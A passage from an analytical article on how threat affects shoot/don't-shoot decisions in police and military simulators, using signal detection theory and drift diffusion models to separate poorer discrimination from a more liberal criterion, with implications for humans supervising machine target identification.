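# How Threat Changes Shoot or Don't-Shoot Decisions in Simulations, and What This Predicts for People Supervising Machine Target Identification

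## What shoot/don't-shoot simulations test

In a shoot/don't-shoot task, a person must fire at armed or enemy figures and hold fire at unarmed or friendly ones. Police forces and armies use these tasks for training, and psychologists use them in experiments because a simulator lets them count wrongful shootings without anyone dying. Many of these experiments test whether people under threat, meaning those who expect to get hurt, shoot more unarmed or friendly figures, and if so, why. The question comes mostly from policing, but it also applies to people who approve or stop attacks on targets picked out by a weapon's software.

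In the simplest version, the participant sits at a desktop computer. Burd, Burrow and Guyll (2024), in *Pulling away from the trigger*, gave this version to 521 people, mostly students. The screen shows an empty scene, such as a park or a street, and another may replace it after about half a second. Then a man appears holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or a wallet. The participant has 630 milliseconds to press one key to shoot or another not to shoot, and then gets feedback from a sound and a running score. Each person does this 100 times after a short practice.

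A trial has four possible outcomes: a hit (shooting an armed figure), a miss (not shooting an armed figure), a false alarm (shooting an unarmed figure) and a correct rejection (not shooting an unarmed figure). These terms come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells two classes apart from how much evidence that person requires before saying "threat". Participants in the experiment by Burd and colleagues shot 85 percent of the armed men and 16 percent of the unarmed ones. The two rates need to be read together, because a participant who shot everyone would hit every armed man without telling armed from unarmed.

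Burd and colleagues dropped trials in which people ran out of time, so their error rates describe only the decisions people managed to make. Their degrees of freedom suggest that this removed about one trial in seven. The scoring also affects the error rates. A hit earns 10 points and a correct rejection earns 5, while a false alarm loses 20 and a miss loses 40. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017) used the same values in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* and explained that the scheme deliberately biases people toward shooting, to roughly mimic what an officer stands to lose. Under this scheme, shooting earns more points on average than not shooting whenever the chance of a gun is above one in three. The rules therefore probably encourage some of the 16 percent, and the informative comparison is between conditions that share the same rules.

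The short time limit has a basis in real encounters. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Heusler and Sutter (2022) describe an experiment in which suspects holding a gun pointed at the ground needed 360 milliseconds on average to raise it, aim and fire. Officers who already had their guns aimed at the suspect needed 380 milliseconds to shoot back. Because waiting for certainty may take too long, officers who shoot without it will sometimes shoot a man holding a wallet.

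### The main kinds of simulation

The computer version is usually called the first-person shooter task. Researchers in the field rely on it because it is cheap to run and yields many decisions per person. Pleskac and colleagues, for example, collected up to 320 from each participant, with time limits between 630 and 850 milliseconds. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, thought that shoot-or-hold decisions of this kind were probably the closest experimental match to a consequential police decision. The task is still in use, and *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (2026) gave it to police officers and civilians.

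The task leaves out much of a real encounter. The man is only a photograph, so he cannot reach, turn or obey an order, and the participant cannot take cover or ask to see his hands. Half the men are armed, but Harman and colleagues point out that encounters warranting lethal force are very rare in police work. Participants also hold fire by pressing a key, whereas on the street holding fire means withholding an action, often one the body has already prepared.

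In life-size video simulations, participants hold a weapon. *Identifying psychophysiological indices of expert vs. novice performance in deadly force judgment* (Johnson, Stone and colleagues, 2014) used a commercial police trainer with a screen 18 feet wide and 10 feet high. The pistol was a Glock with an infrared emitter in its barrel, and a sensor recorded where each shot landed and how long after the threat became visible it was fired. The scenes, performed by paid actors, lasted one to three minutes and covered vehicle stops, suspicious persons and domestic disturbances. An accurate shot triggered a clip of the suspect falling.

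Such scenes give the participant a story to follow and time to read behavior, but each takes minutes, and participants completed only 27 in a day-long session. It is also unclear how many scenes called for shooting. According to the paper's abstract, one third justified deadly force, but according to its methods section, 35 percent of the pool did not require it. This discrepancy matters because people who encounter guns more often have more reason to expect them.

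Armed forces have larger versions of these simulations. *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress* describes a US Army simulator in which five screens showing a quarry surround the participant through 300 degrees. A tone signals where to look, and two figures come out from behind objects for two seconds. Either both are friends, or one is a foe with a black pistol. The participant carries an M-4 rifle that shoots an infrared beam and uses carbon dioxide for recoil. Participants hold fire by doing nothing, so a failure to shoot the foe looks the same in the data whether or not the participant noticed him. *Linking Emotional Reactivity Between Laboratory Tasks and Immersive Environments* reports on the same simulator with a foe who fires at the participant, which adds a cue beyond the object in his hand. *Heart rate of fire* used the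 US Marine Corps' main marksmanship trainer for shoot/don't-shoot scenarios. Participants face its single screen, about six feet wide, from 15 feet away.

The equipment can affect the decision. In *When failure is not an option*, Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024) had officers respond to video scenarios with a gas-operated handgun. The gun jammed for five or six of them because rapid fire froze the valve. Video scenarios also pose no physical danger unless the experimenters add a device that can hurt participants.

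In live role-play, participants face a real person and carry their service pistol, or a copy of it, adapted to fire cartridges that mark whatever they hit with colored soap. In *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses*, police recruits walked up a 20-meter hallway, opened the last door, searched the room for a person and fired six shots from about five meters while using the doorway as cover. Live role-play comes closest to the physical side of an armed encounter. But every recruit in that study had to fire, so it measured marksmanship under stress, not whom people choose to shoot. Even when role-players do surrender or pull out phones, each run takes so long that a participant may face only a few decisions. That is too few to estimate one person's error rate, so live scenarios are better suited to comparing groups than to assessing individuals.

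Researchers use virtual reality to try to combine the repetitions of a computer task with the movement of a live one. Alexander, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Oscillatory Neural Correlates of Police Firearms Decision-Making in Virtual Reality*, tested 27 British police officers authorized to carry firearms, along with people who had no police experience. Each participant wore a headset and stood in a virtual walled courtyard. A man walked out from behind a wall with a handgun, a knife or a drinks can, and the participant had to draw a pistol, draw a Taser or press a safety button accordingly. The man then attacked or surrendered, and the participant fired or pressed the safety button. Police instructors had advised on splitting the task into these two steps. Each person completed 200 trials in about 35 minutes.

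The split improves on most designs, since officers usually prepare before they decide. It also changes the test, because by the second step the participant already knows what the man is holding and has to judge what he will do with it. The man with the can always surrendered, so no participant had to judge an apparently harmless man who turned dangerous. Headsets also have practical faults. *A Psychophysiological Model of Firearms Training in Police Officers* reports interviews in which officers who had tried a virtual firearms trainer complained of trouble aiming, a blurred picture and a controller that did not feel enough like a weapon.

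How far any of these results carry over to real encounters is an open question. In 2019, *Complex Motor Learning and Police Training* reported that no known study had validated simulators for training use-of-force decisions.

### How experimenters add threat

Participants know that a screen can't hurt them, so experimenters who study threat have to make mistakes painful. Several Dutch experiments used a device beside the screen that fires plastic pellets at the officer's legs. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) calls this device a shootback cannon. Trainers and researchers can also use a shock knife, which is a blunt training knife with an electrified edge, or a shock belt, which gives its wearer a jolt on command.

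Laboratories more often use threat of shock, in which electrodes attached to the participant may deliver an unpleasant electric shock, often for an error. Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, used this method with civilians and police recruits in a brain scanner. One of two opponents appeared on the screen and, after a delay, drew either a gun or a phone. The participant pressed a button to shoot if it was a gun and did nothing if it was a phone. An error or a late shot brought a shock with one opponent and only an on-screen message with the other. Each participant therefore made the same decision many times with and without threat, and knew which condition applied. *Neural patterns of threat response in adolescents* describes a very similar task in which the opponent waits between half a second and seven seconds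 before drawing, and a policeman in the background "shoots" participants who fire at a phone or fire too early.

Experiments can produce the same behavior for different reasons, depending on which errors lead to pain. If participants are hurt only when they hesitate, firing early is a sensible way to avoid pain, and a rise in false alarms need not involve any failure of judgment. Hashemi and colleagues punished both hesitation and false alarms, so shooting at everything would not have kept a participant safe.

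### How common the design is

Nine of the 15 studies in the review by Li and Cui used a shoot/no-shoot design, which gives some idea of how much researchers rely on this format. Li and Cui searched four databases for studies that tracked officers' or trainees' eye movements during use-of-force tasks. They found 103 records and kept 15 studies, published between 2010 and 2025. The review sorts outcomes into correct shooting, correct non-shooting, erroneous shooting and erroneous non-shooting, which correspond to the hit, correct rejection, false alarm and miss.

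Nine of 15 is probably too high a proportion for police research in general, because "shoot/do not shoot scenario" was one of the search terms. The evidence is also narrow, since all 15 studies came from Europe or North America and the smallest had seven participants. The review is most useful as an overview of the research, because some of the figures it quotes from other studies are inconsistent. It gives the same fall in reaction time after training, from 969 to 551 milliseconds, for police trainees in one study and experienced officers in another, and elsewhere gives the trainees' starting time as 1,083 milliseconds.

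### The same decision when a machine has already answered

A machine identification is a system's classification of a person or object as a target. Under many of the arrangements that governments and militaries propose, a human supervisor checks that classification and, like participants in the simulations, must choose between two answers, "target" or "not a target", often under time pressure. One recent variant of the computer task is close to the supervisor's task. In *Effects of mindful breathing meditation on stereotype expression*, German participants saw the usual armed and unarmed men but pressed a key only to report whether a gun was present, not to "shoot".

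A system with a human in the loop engages a target only if the supervisor authorizes it, while a system with a human on the loop engages unless the supervisor stops it. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) uses "on the loop" more loosely, for a system that makes some decisions itself while a person can always intervene. Its example is a self-aiming rifle that will not operate until a person has selected the target. Under the first definitions, that rifle has a human in the loop. Those definitions are more useful here because they specify what happens when the supervisor does nothing.

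| Outcome | Participant in a simulator | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Shoots an armed figure | Authorizes an attack on a real threat | Lets an attack on a real threat proceed |
| Miss | Does not shoot an armed figure | Withholds authorization against a real threat | Stops an attack on a real threat |
| False alarm | Shoots an unarmed figure | Authorizes an attack on a non-threat | Lets an attack on a non-threat proceed |
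| Correct rejection | Holds fire at an unarmed figure | Withholds authorization against a non-threat | Stops an attack on a non-threat |

A supervisor on the loop who freezes has in effect fired, because the machine goes ahead unless someone stops it, whereas a simulator participant who freezes shoots nobody. Like simulator participants, supervisors can have very little time. *Warfare* cites the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as systems that may allow human control, although no person can monitor and react at anything like the machine's pace.

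The other large difference is that simulator participants see the figure and judge for themselves, while supervisors may rely on information from the system. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) worked out mathematically how much a person contributes to the outcome when automation shares the job. They concluded that the contribution is often small, even when the person's formal role is major. In the extreme case, all the supervisor's information comes through the system and they cannot check it independently, so skill at telling a pistol from a phone is of little use.

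The first question is whether threat makes people shoot more non-threats because they see less well or because they become readier to fire. The second is whether either effect would occur in a supervisor who holds no weapon, may sit far from the danger and has already seen the machine's answer. The experiments provide much more direct evidence on the first question. Hardly any of them included a machine, and Li and Cui describe none in which software had identified the figure before the officer did, so predictions about supervisors have to rest mostly on the parts of the decision that supervising shares with shooting.

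## Telling poorer discrimination from greater readiness to shoot

If threat raises false alarms, the right remedy depends on the cause. Sharper images or more time to look could help someone who sees less well, but would do little for someone who has become readier to fire. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of quality inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because they have become more reluctant to call an item faulty, so remedies for poor discrimination would not help them.

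Signal detection theory separates the two changes by treating evidence as noisy. It represents the observer's impression of how much a held object resembles a gun as a single number. Guns produce higher numbers on average, but a phone in poor light may produce a higher number than a pistol half hidden by a sleeve. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy attributes the variation partly to the scene and partly to the observer, whose neurons respond differently to the same image on different occasions.

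Over many figures, the numbers form two overlapping bell curves, one for unarmed figures and one, centered on a higher number, for armed figures. The observer sets a criterion on the scale and shoots whenever the number exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of the armed curve above the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the share of the unarmed curve above it. Lowering the criterion therefore raises both rates. To get both more hits and fewer false alarms, the observer needs curves that overlap less.

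### Calculating sensitivity and criterion

Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the peaks. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(12%) is −1.18.

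A hypothetical officer shoots 90 percent of armed figures and 12 percent of unarmed ones. The 12 percent false alarm rate means the criterion is 1.18 standard deviations above the peak of the unarmed curve, and the 90 percent hit rate means it is 1.28 below the peak of the armed curve. The distance between the peaks, d′, is therefore 2.46. The midpoint is 1.23 from each peak, so the criterion is 0.05 below the midpoint, and c is −0.05. A negative c means a bias toward shooting, but this bias is almost too small to matter.

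Now suppose that threat raises the officer's false alarm rate to 18 percent. Two versions of this result have quite different explanations:

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 12% | 2.46 | −0.05 |
| Threat, criterion shift | 94% | 18% | 2.47 | −0.32 |
| Threat, sensitivity loss | 84% | 18% | 1.91 | −0.04 |

In the first version, the officer tells guns from phones as well as before but fires on weaker evidence. In the second, the officer requires as much evidence as before but tells them apart less well. The rate of wrongful shootings is 18 percent in both, so only the hit rate distinguishes the two versions. The overall percentage of correct decisions can mislead, because it falls from 89 to 88 in the first version even though the officer's sensitivity is unchanged.

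Publications define the criterion differently. Landy measures it from the peak of the lower curve, so subtracting d′/2 gives the c used here. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some researchers leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, so their negative values indicate a bias toward "no".

### When it pays to shoot on weak evidence

The best criterion depends on how common threats are and on what each outcome is worth. Suppose the evidence leaves a probability p that a figure is a threat. On average, shooting is worth p times the value of a hit, minus (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Holding fire is worth (1 − p) times the value of a correct rejection, minus p times the cost of a miss. Setting these equal and rearranging shows that shooting is better when the odds of a threat, p/(1 − p), exceed

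(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss).

By Bayes' rule, those odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the armed curve at the observed number divided by the height of the unarmed curve there. Moving the base rates to the other side gives the likelihood ratio at which a person should start shooting:

β = [P(non-threat)/P(threat)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)/(value of hit + cost of miss)]

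If the two curves have the same spread, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint. The best criterion is therefore c = ln β / d′. When β is below 1, c is negative, so the person should be biased toward shooting.

With half the figures armed, the usual points in the first-person shooter task give β = (5 + 20)/(10 + 40) = 0.5, and for a d′ of 2.46 the best criterion is −0.28. The officer in the example would average 3.5 points per figure when calm. The criterion shift would raise that average to 3.75, even though the officer would shoot 50% more unarmed people. The sensitivity loss would instead lower it to 1.25.

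A real threat changes the payoffs in the same direction. If both errors are equally bad, correct decisions earn nothing extra and half the figures are armed, β is 1 and the best criterion is neutral. A miss that may get the shooter killed is worse for the shooter. If it is twice as bad, β halves and the best criterion moves to −0.28, about as far as the officer's criterion moved in the example. Lynn and Barrett (2014) argue more generally in *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory* that people may treat ambiguous cases as threats when missing a threat is very harmful or threats are common. A liberal criterion under threat therefore doesn't by itself show that fear has damaged someone's judgment.

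The calculation does not show that the shift was justified either, because it weighs the errors as the shooter would, and the man holding the phone would consider a false alarm much worse. Base rates can also outweigh the relative harm of the two errors. If one figure in 20 is armed and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, β is 9.5 and the best criterion is +0.92. At that criterion, the officer would miss 38 percent of threats to keep false alarms below 2 percent. A miss would have to be more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm before a bias toward shooting was best. A criterion that suits simulators in which half the figures are armed could therefore leave officers far too ready to shoot on the street. A supervisor's base rate also depends on the machine, which selects the figures the supervisor sees, so Douer and Meyer model the two as one system.

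Landy reports that when base rates or payoffs become unequal, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Proposed explanations are that they work with distorted probabilities or that the noise in the evidence does not follow a bell curve. Results from the computer task were similar. In the experiment by Burd and colleagues, the average rates of 85 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms correspond to a d′ of 2.03 and a c of −0.02, but a c of about −0.34 would have earned the most points. Participants may have cared less about the points than about not shooting unarmed men.

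If the same shock follows both errors, as in the task by Hashemi and colleagues, it adds equally to the top and bottom of the payoff ratio and moves β toward 1. With the usual points and a shock that feels as bad as losing 50 of them, β rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the best criterion moves from −0.28 to −0.12, so participants should be less ready to shoot. Greater readiness to shoot in such an experiment needs another explanation, such as participants finding one kind of error worse than the other or reacting before weighing the outcomes.

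### Problems with simulator data

The calculation always gives two numbers, but several common features of simulator studies can put a change under the wrong heading.

Easy targets make a criterion shift look partly like a loss of sensitivity, because small changes in a hit rate near 100 percent produce large changes in z. Going from 98 to 99 percent moves z by about as much as going from 50 to 61 percent. Suppose officers shoot 99 percent of armed figures, and a pure criterion shift raises their false alarms from 12 to 18 percent. Their hit rate should rise to 99.5 percent, which is one fewer miss per 200 armed figures. If the experiment is too short to detect that difference, the hit rate appears unchanged, and the formulas give a fall in d′ of 0.26 and a liberal shift of only 0.13.

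Having few trials makes the two effects hard to tell apart. With 50 armed and 50 unarmed figures in each condition, one person's change in d′ has a standard error of about 0.45, and the change in c about 0.24. The changes in the invented example were 0.55 and 0.27, so a hundred decisions per condition would not reliably show which effect had occurred in a given officer. Averaging over many participants helps, but many studies have far fewer trials per person. For example, in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty in military personnel*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) calculated both measures for soldiers who made 15 shoot/don't-shoot decisions per session. If about half of 15 figures are enemies, a single error changes the hit rate or the false-alarm rate by more than 10 percentage points.

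A hit rate or false-alarm rate of 0 or 1 has an infinite z-score, which happens, for example, when someone shoots every armed figure. Researchers usually correct for this in one of two ways. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to every participant's number of hits and number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of trials behind each rate. The other rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. Under either rule, the corrected z-score depends largely on the number of trials. With the log-linear rule, a perfect score on 10 armed figures gives a z of 1.69, and a perfect score on 100 gives 2.58.

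*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d′* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two rules by simulating thousands of experiments with a known d′. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. Both became more biased as the criterion moved further from neutral. In one extreme case, with a true d′ of 1, a false alarm rate of 95 percent and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average of 0.56. In threat experiments, the correction does not affect both conditions equally. If threat only makes people readier to fire, more of them will shoot every armed figure, the correction will lower their scores, and the average d′ may fall even though their discrimination has not changed.

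The formulas assume that the two curves have equal variances, and so the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect and point out that yes-or-no data cannot test it, since one hit rate and one false alarm rate are just enough to calculate d′ and c. Suppose the armed curve in the example is one and a half times as wide as the unarmed curve. A pure criterion shift that raises false alarms from 12 to 18 percent then raises hits only to 93 percent, and d′ appears to fall from 2.46 to 2.37. If the unarmed curve is wider, d′ appears to rise. A wider unarmed curve is quite plausible in the computer task, where the harmless objects include phones, wallets and cameras while the weapons are all handguns.

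Confidence ratings can test the assumption of equal spreads. If participants rate how sure they are that a figure is armed, the experimenter can treat each level of confidence as a separate criterion and get several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same person. Plotted as z scores, the pairs should fall on a line with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal. A different slope doesn't prove that the spreads are unequal, because it may result from averaging over items that differ in difficulty. Pratte, Rouder and Morey (2010), in *Separating Mnemonic Process From Participant and Item Effects in the Assessment of ROC Asymmetries*, tested this explanation for memory experiments, and photographs of armed men surely differ in difficulty too.

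Averaging shooting rates across people can make their discrimination look worse than it is. Suppose two officers both have a d′ of 2.46, but one has a c of −0.8 and the other +0.8. The first shoots 98 percent of armed figures and 33 percent of unarmed ones, and the second shoots 67 and 2 percent. Their average rates are about 82 and 18 percent, which give a d′ of only 1.85. If threat makes some officers more ready to shoot and others less ready, the d′ calculated from their pooled rates will therefore fall even if each officer discriminates as well as before. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and bias, but it is hard to know in advance who they are. Calculating d′ separately for each person avoids this problem, but a person's d′ will still be underestimated if their criterion shifts during the session, and Landy cites experiments in which criteria do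 shift.

*Shots that miss.* A life-size simulator may record a hit only if the shot strikes the armed figure. An officer who recognizes the gun, fires and misses then gets the same score as one who mistakes the gun for a phone and doesn't fire. Suppose threat produces a pure criterion shift, so that the officer fires at 94 percent of armed figures and 18 percent of unarmed ones, but about one in ten shots at armed figures misses. The recorded hit rate is 84 percent. If every shot at an unarmed figure counts as a false alarm, whether or not it strikes the figure, the false-alarm rate stays at 18 percent. These scores match the last row of the table above, which shows a pure loss of sensitivity, even though the officer's sensitivity did not change.

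Better aim can be mistaken for better judgment because the two can vary separately. In *Measuring Lethal Force Performance in the Lab*, Blacker, Pettijohn and colleagues (2021) had people with different amounts of experience complete marksmanship and shoot/don't-shoot scenarios on a video game and a military-grade simulator. They measured shooting accuracy by the hit rate and decisions by the false alarm rate, and their results suggested that the two are independent. On the military simulator, participants with firearms expertise were more accurate than novices but no better at avoiding unintended casualties. A d′ calculated from those hit rates would probably make the experts look better at telling friend from foe. Recording each trigger pull separately from where the shot lands would avoid this problem.

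### Evidence that builds up over time

Signal detection theory treats the decision as if it rested on a single glance, and it doesn't predict how long the decision takes. An evidence accumulation model describes how information builds up as the person looks, and it also predicts decision time. Pleskac and colleagues, who were studying racial bias, used the best-known version, the drift diffusion model. The evidence starts at some level between two boundaries, one for "shoot" and one for "don't shoot". As the person keeps looking, each new bit of noisy information pushes the level up or down, and the first boundary it reaches determines the response.

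The starting point is the level of evidence before the person takes in any information from the object, and a starting point nearer the "shoot" boundary is a bias toward shooting. The drift rate is the average direction and strength of the incoming evidence. It is estimated separately for guns, where it is normally positive, and for harmless objects, where it is normally negative. The boundary separation sets how much evidence the person gathers before responding. Non-decision time is the time needed to take in the image and move the finger.

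These parts do not map neatly onto d′ and c:

| Change in the model | Main effect on d′ and c |
|---|---|
| Start moves toward "shoot" | c becomes more negative |
| Drift rates for guns and harmless objects move closer together | d′ falls |
| Both drift rates move equally toward "shoot" | c becomes more negative |
| Boundaries move closer together | d′ falls |
| Non-decision time changes | None, unless responses arrive too late to count |

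The drift rate is the closest match to d′, but it measures the quality of the evidence per unit of time, whereas d′ also depends on how long the person looks. When the decision process starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise is scaled to 1, the proportion of correct decisions is 1/(1 + e^(−a × v)), where a is the boundary separation and v is the size of the drift rate, so halving either one reduces accuracy by the same amount.

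With an invented drift rate of 2, upward for guns and downward for phones, a person whose boundaries are 1.36 apart is right 94 percent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.08. With boundaries 1.0 apart, the person is right 88 percent of the time, and d′ is 2.36. In a signal detection analysis this would look like a large loss of sensitivity, although the person takes in evidence at the same rate and only stops sooner. The difference shows up in response times, because the average decision takes about 190 milliseconds instead of 300. Both separations are realistic. Pleskac and colleagues estimated 1.36 in a study that allowed 850 milliseconds per response, and 1.04 and 0.99 in two studies that allowed 630. Threat could plausibly lower d′ in the same way, by making people hurry.

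The criterion, c, is just as ambiguous. It locates the cut-off relative to the two curves, so it changes in the same way whether the person accepts weaker evidence or every object starts to look more like a gun. Pleskac and colleagues showed how this can mislead. They smudged the object in half of the images seen by 38 students, which plainly changed what the students could see. Misses rose from 9 to 13 percent, but false alarms fell from 12 to 10 percent. In a signal detection analysis, the criterion became more conservative, with c rising by 0.15, and d′ did not credibly change. In the accumulation model, the smudged guns instead provided weaker evidence. The researchers' explanation was that even a phone or wallet looks slightly like a gun, so smudging removed some evidence for shooting from both kinds of object.

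A shift in c under threat could be the reverse of this, with frightened people seeing harmless objects as more gunlike. "Readiness to shoot" is a fair name for what c measures if it covers both this change in perception and a willingness to shoot on less evidence. The two may need different remedies, because telling people to demand more evidence will not correct what they see.

The accumulation model can help here, but only with a lot of data. Pleskac and colleagues note that researchers often fit it to more than 2,000 trials per person in each condition. They used far fewer by fitting all participants together, so that each person's results informed the estimates for the others. In tests on simulated data, this approach found the true effect more than 92 percent of the time and never attributed it to the wrong part of the model. They still had too little data to include refinements such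 as a drift rate that varies from trial to trial. A police simulator that presents 27 scenes in a day yields far too few decisions for this analysis, and aim and movement also complicate the response times.

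## Police officers facing opponents who fire back

*Shoot or don't shoot? Why police officers are more inclined to shoot when they're anxious* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) reports the main experiment on whether officers are more likely to shoot surrendering people when the officers themselves may get hurt. Thirty-six police officers faced video suspects who appeared suddenly and either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered.

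*The Anxiety Bias*, an article summarizing the experiment, describes the set-up. The officers had almost 15 years of service on average, and all but three were men. They stood five meters from a six-meter-wide screen showing life-size suspects, and held a Walther P5 pistol that fired blanks and carried a laser. Each officer faced 48 suspects with the shootback cannon on and 48 with it off, and the order of the two conditions varied between officers. When on, the cannon fired its 15-millimeter projectiles only in trials with an armed suspect, and it hit each officer five to seven times. It stayed in place when it was off, but the officers knew it would not fire.

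With the cannon on, the officers reported more anxiety and mental effort, and their hearts beat faster. Of the variation not due to stable differences between officers, the cannon accounted for about 50 percent in anxiety, 27 percent in effort and 14 percent in heart rate. The researchers acknowledged that the cannon causes only modest anxiety compared with a real armed encounter, and that their volunteers were less anxious by temperament than the general population.

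### What the cannon changed

| Measure | Cannon off | Cannon on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering suspects shot | 11.81% | 18.29% |
| Time taken to shoot an armed suspect | 493 ms | 467 ms |
| Shot accuracy | 83.71% | 78.14% |
| Time spent looking at an armed suspect (correct trials) | 394 ms | 372 ms |

Li and Cui give exact false alarm rates that amount to a 55 percent increase, although they describe it as nearly a doubling. If half of the suspects surrendered, the average officer wrongly shot 2.8 out of 24 with the cannon off and 4.4 out of 24 with it on. Across all 36 officers, that would be 56 more wrongful shootings.

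The error rate is already high with the cannon off. In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024) put 52 police cadets through video scenarios on a firing range, and the cadets shot no unarmed people. Officers probably make many errors when suspects jump out and must be shot within half a second, even if nothing can hurt the officers. The increase under threat is therefore more informative than either rate by itself, and it might be much smaller in scenes that give officers time to look.

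### Whether the officers' criterion moved

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues describe the result as a response bias toward shooting. That is a claim about the criterion, and false alarms alone can't establish it. The results that *The Anxiety Bias* and Li and Cui quote don't include d′, c, or the share of armed suspects the officers fired at.

The 83.71 and 78.14 percent figures measure marksmanship, so they can't be used as signal-detection hit rates. If they were, d′ would fall from 2.17 to 1.68 while c moved by only 0.04, and threat would seem to make officers worse at telling armed from surrendering suspects while hardly changing their readiness to shoot.

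The false alarms show that the cut-off moved 0.28 standard deviations closer to the peak of the curve for surrendering suspects. Without the missing hit rates, we can't tell how much of this shift is a change in d′ and how much is a change in c. The table is an illustration based on the assumption that officers fired at 95 percent of armed suspects with the cannon off.

| Armed suspects fired at with the cannon on | Change in d′ | Change in c |
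|---|---|---|
| 97.3% | 0 | −0.28 |
| 95% | −0.28 | −0.14 |
| 91.4% | −0.56 | 0 |

With 24 armed suspects per condition, the difference between the top and bottom rows is only about one and a half suspects per officer. *The Anxiety Bias* reports that officers largely kept their ability to engage real threats. If they fired at no fewer armed suspects than before, c must have moved toward shooting by at least 0.14. The officers therefore probably shifted their criterion, but they may also have become somewhat worse at telling which suspects were armed.

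### Where the officers looked and how fast they fired

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had two other reasons for thinking that the officers saw as well as before. One was that the officers' gaze hardly changed. Twenty of the officers wore an eye tracker, and the cannon had no significant effect on how they scanned the scene before a suspect appeared, how soon they looked at him or how long they looked at a surrendering suspect. They looked at armed suspects for 22 milliseconds less, but they also fired 26 milliseconds sooner.

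The finding that gaze did not change is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 20 people, a test of this kind has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if the change is about as large, relative to how much officers vary, as the cannon's effect on response times. It could easily miss a smaller one. People can also look straight at a hand and take in less of what it is holding. The suspects appeared suddenly from behind objects, so officers had little time to choose where to look. The researchers suggested this may be why gaze did not change.

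The other reason was that wrongful shots came about 100 milliseconds sooner than correct ones, both with and without the cannon. The average times for correct shots imply that officers shot surrendering suspects after roughly 370 to 390 milliseconds. Officers in the experiment described in Heusler and Sutter's *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* needed about that long just to fire an already aimed gun, which leaves little time to work out what is in someone's hands. Li and Cui give the cannon experiment's times as 380 milliseconds for wrongful shots and 461 for correct ones, but 461 can't be the overall average for correct shots because it is lower than the average in either condition.

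In the simplest evidence accumulation model, a constant bias toward shooting moves the starting point closer to "shoot", which makes wrongful shots more common and all shots faster. But if guns and empty hands provide equally strong evidence in opposite directions, wrongful and correct shots still take the same time on average, so this bias would not explain why the officers' wrongful shots were faster. One possible explanation is that the officers' readiness varied, and most wrongful shots came from trials in which they were close to firing before the suspect appeared. Another is that empty hands were easier to recognize than guns. The difference in speed is consistent with both explanations, but many officers said that with the cannon on, the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot, which favors varying readiness.

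Officers made the same kind of mistake whether the cannon was on or off, but they made it more often when it was on. The errors were just as fast, relative to correct shots, in both conditions, so their speed does not show that anxiety caused a new kind of mistake.

### Expectation, cost or haste

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues explain the result with attentional control theory, which Michael Eysenck and colleagues proposed in 2007. In this theory, a goal-directed system focuses attention on what the person is trying to do, while a stimulus-driven system draws it to whatever stands out. Anxiety weakens the goal-directed system and makes people more sensitive to signs of threat, although extra effort can partly compensate. On this account, an officer who has been hit in the legs expects the next suspect to be armed, needs less evidence before shooting and is less able to stop a mistaken shot.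 The researchers link these changes to weaker control by the prefrontal cortex and greater activity in the amygdala, but they did not measure either.

The theory fits the results, but it would also have fitted quite different ones. In earlier work by the same group, officers under threat looked more at the opponent's head and weapon, as the theory would predict. In this study their gaze stayed much the same, and the researchers concluded that anxiety had affected interpretation instead. *Acute psychological stress does not influence joint position reproduction performance* describes a broader model by Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans in which anxiety can affect attention, interpretation or the physical response. That model may well be right, but it is hard to refute with a single experiment unless it predicts in advance which of the three anxiety will affect.

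A simpler explanation is that the officers responded sensibly to the pain of getting hit. The cannon fired pellets only when the suspect was armed, and officers felt no comparable pain after shooting a suspect who was surrendering. If they believed that shooting quickly would protect them, the cannon increased the penalty for failing to shoot an armed suspect but not for a false alarm. The increase would not have to be large. In the earlier worked example, doubling the penalty for a miss moved the best criterion by 0.28, which is also the shift needed to explain these false alarms if discrimination did not change.

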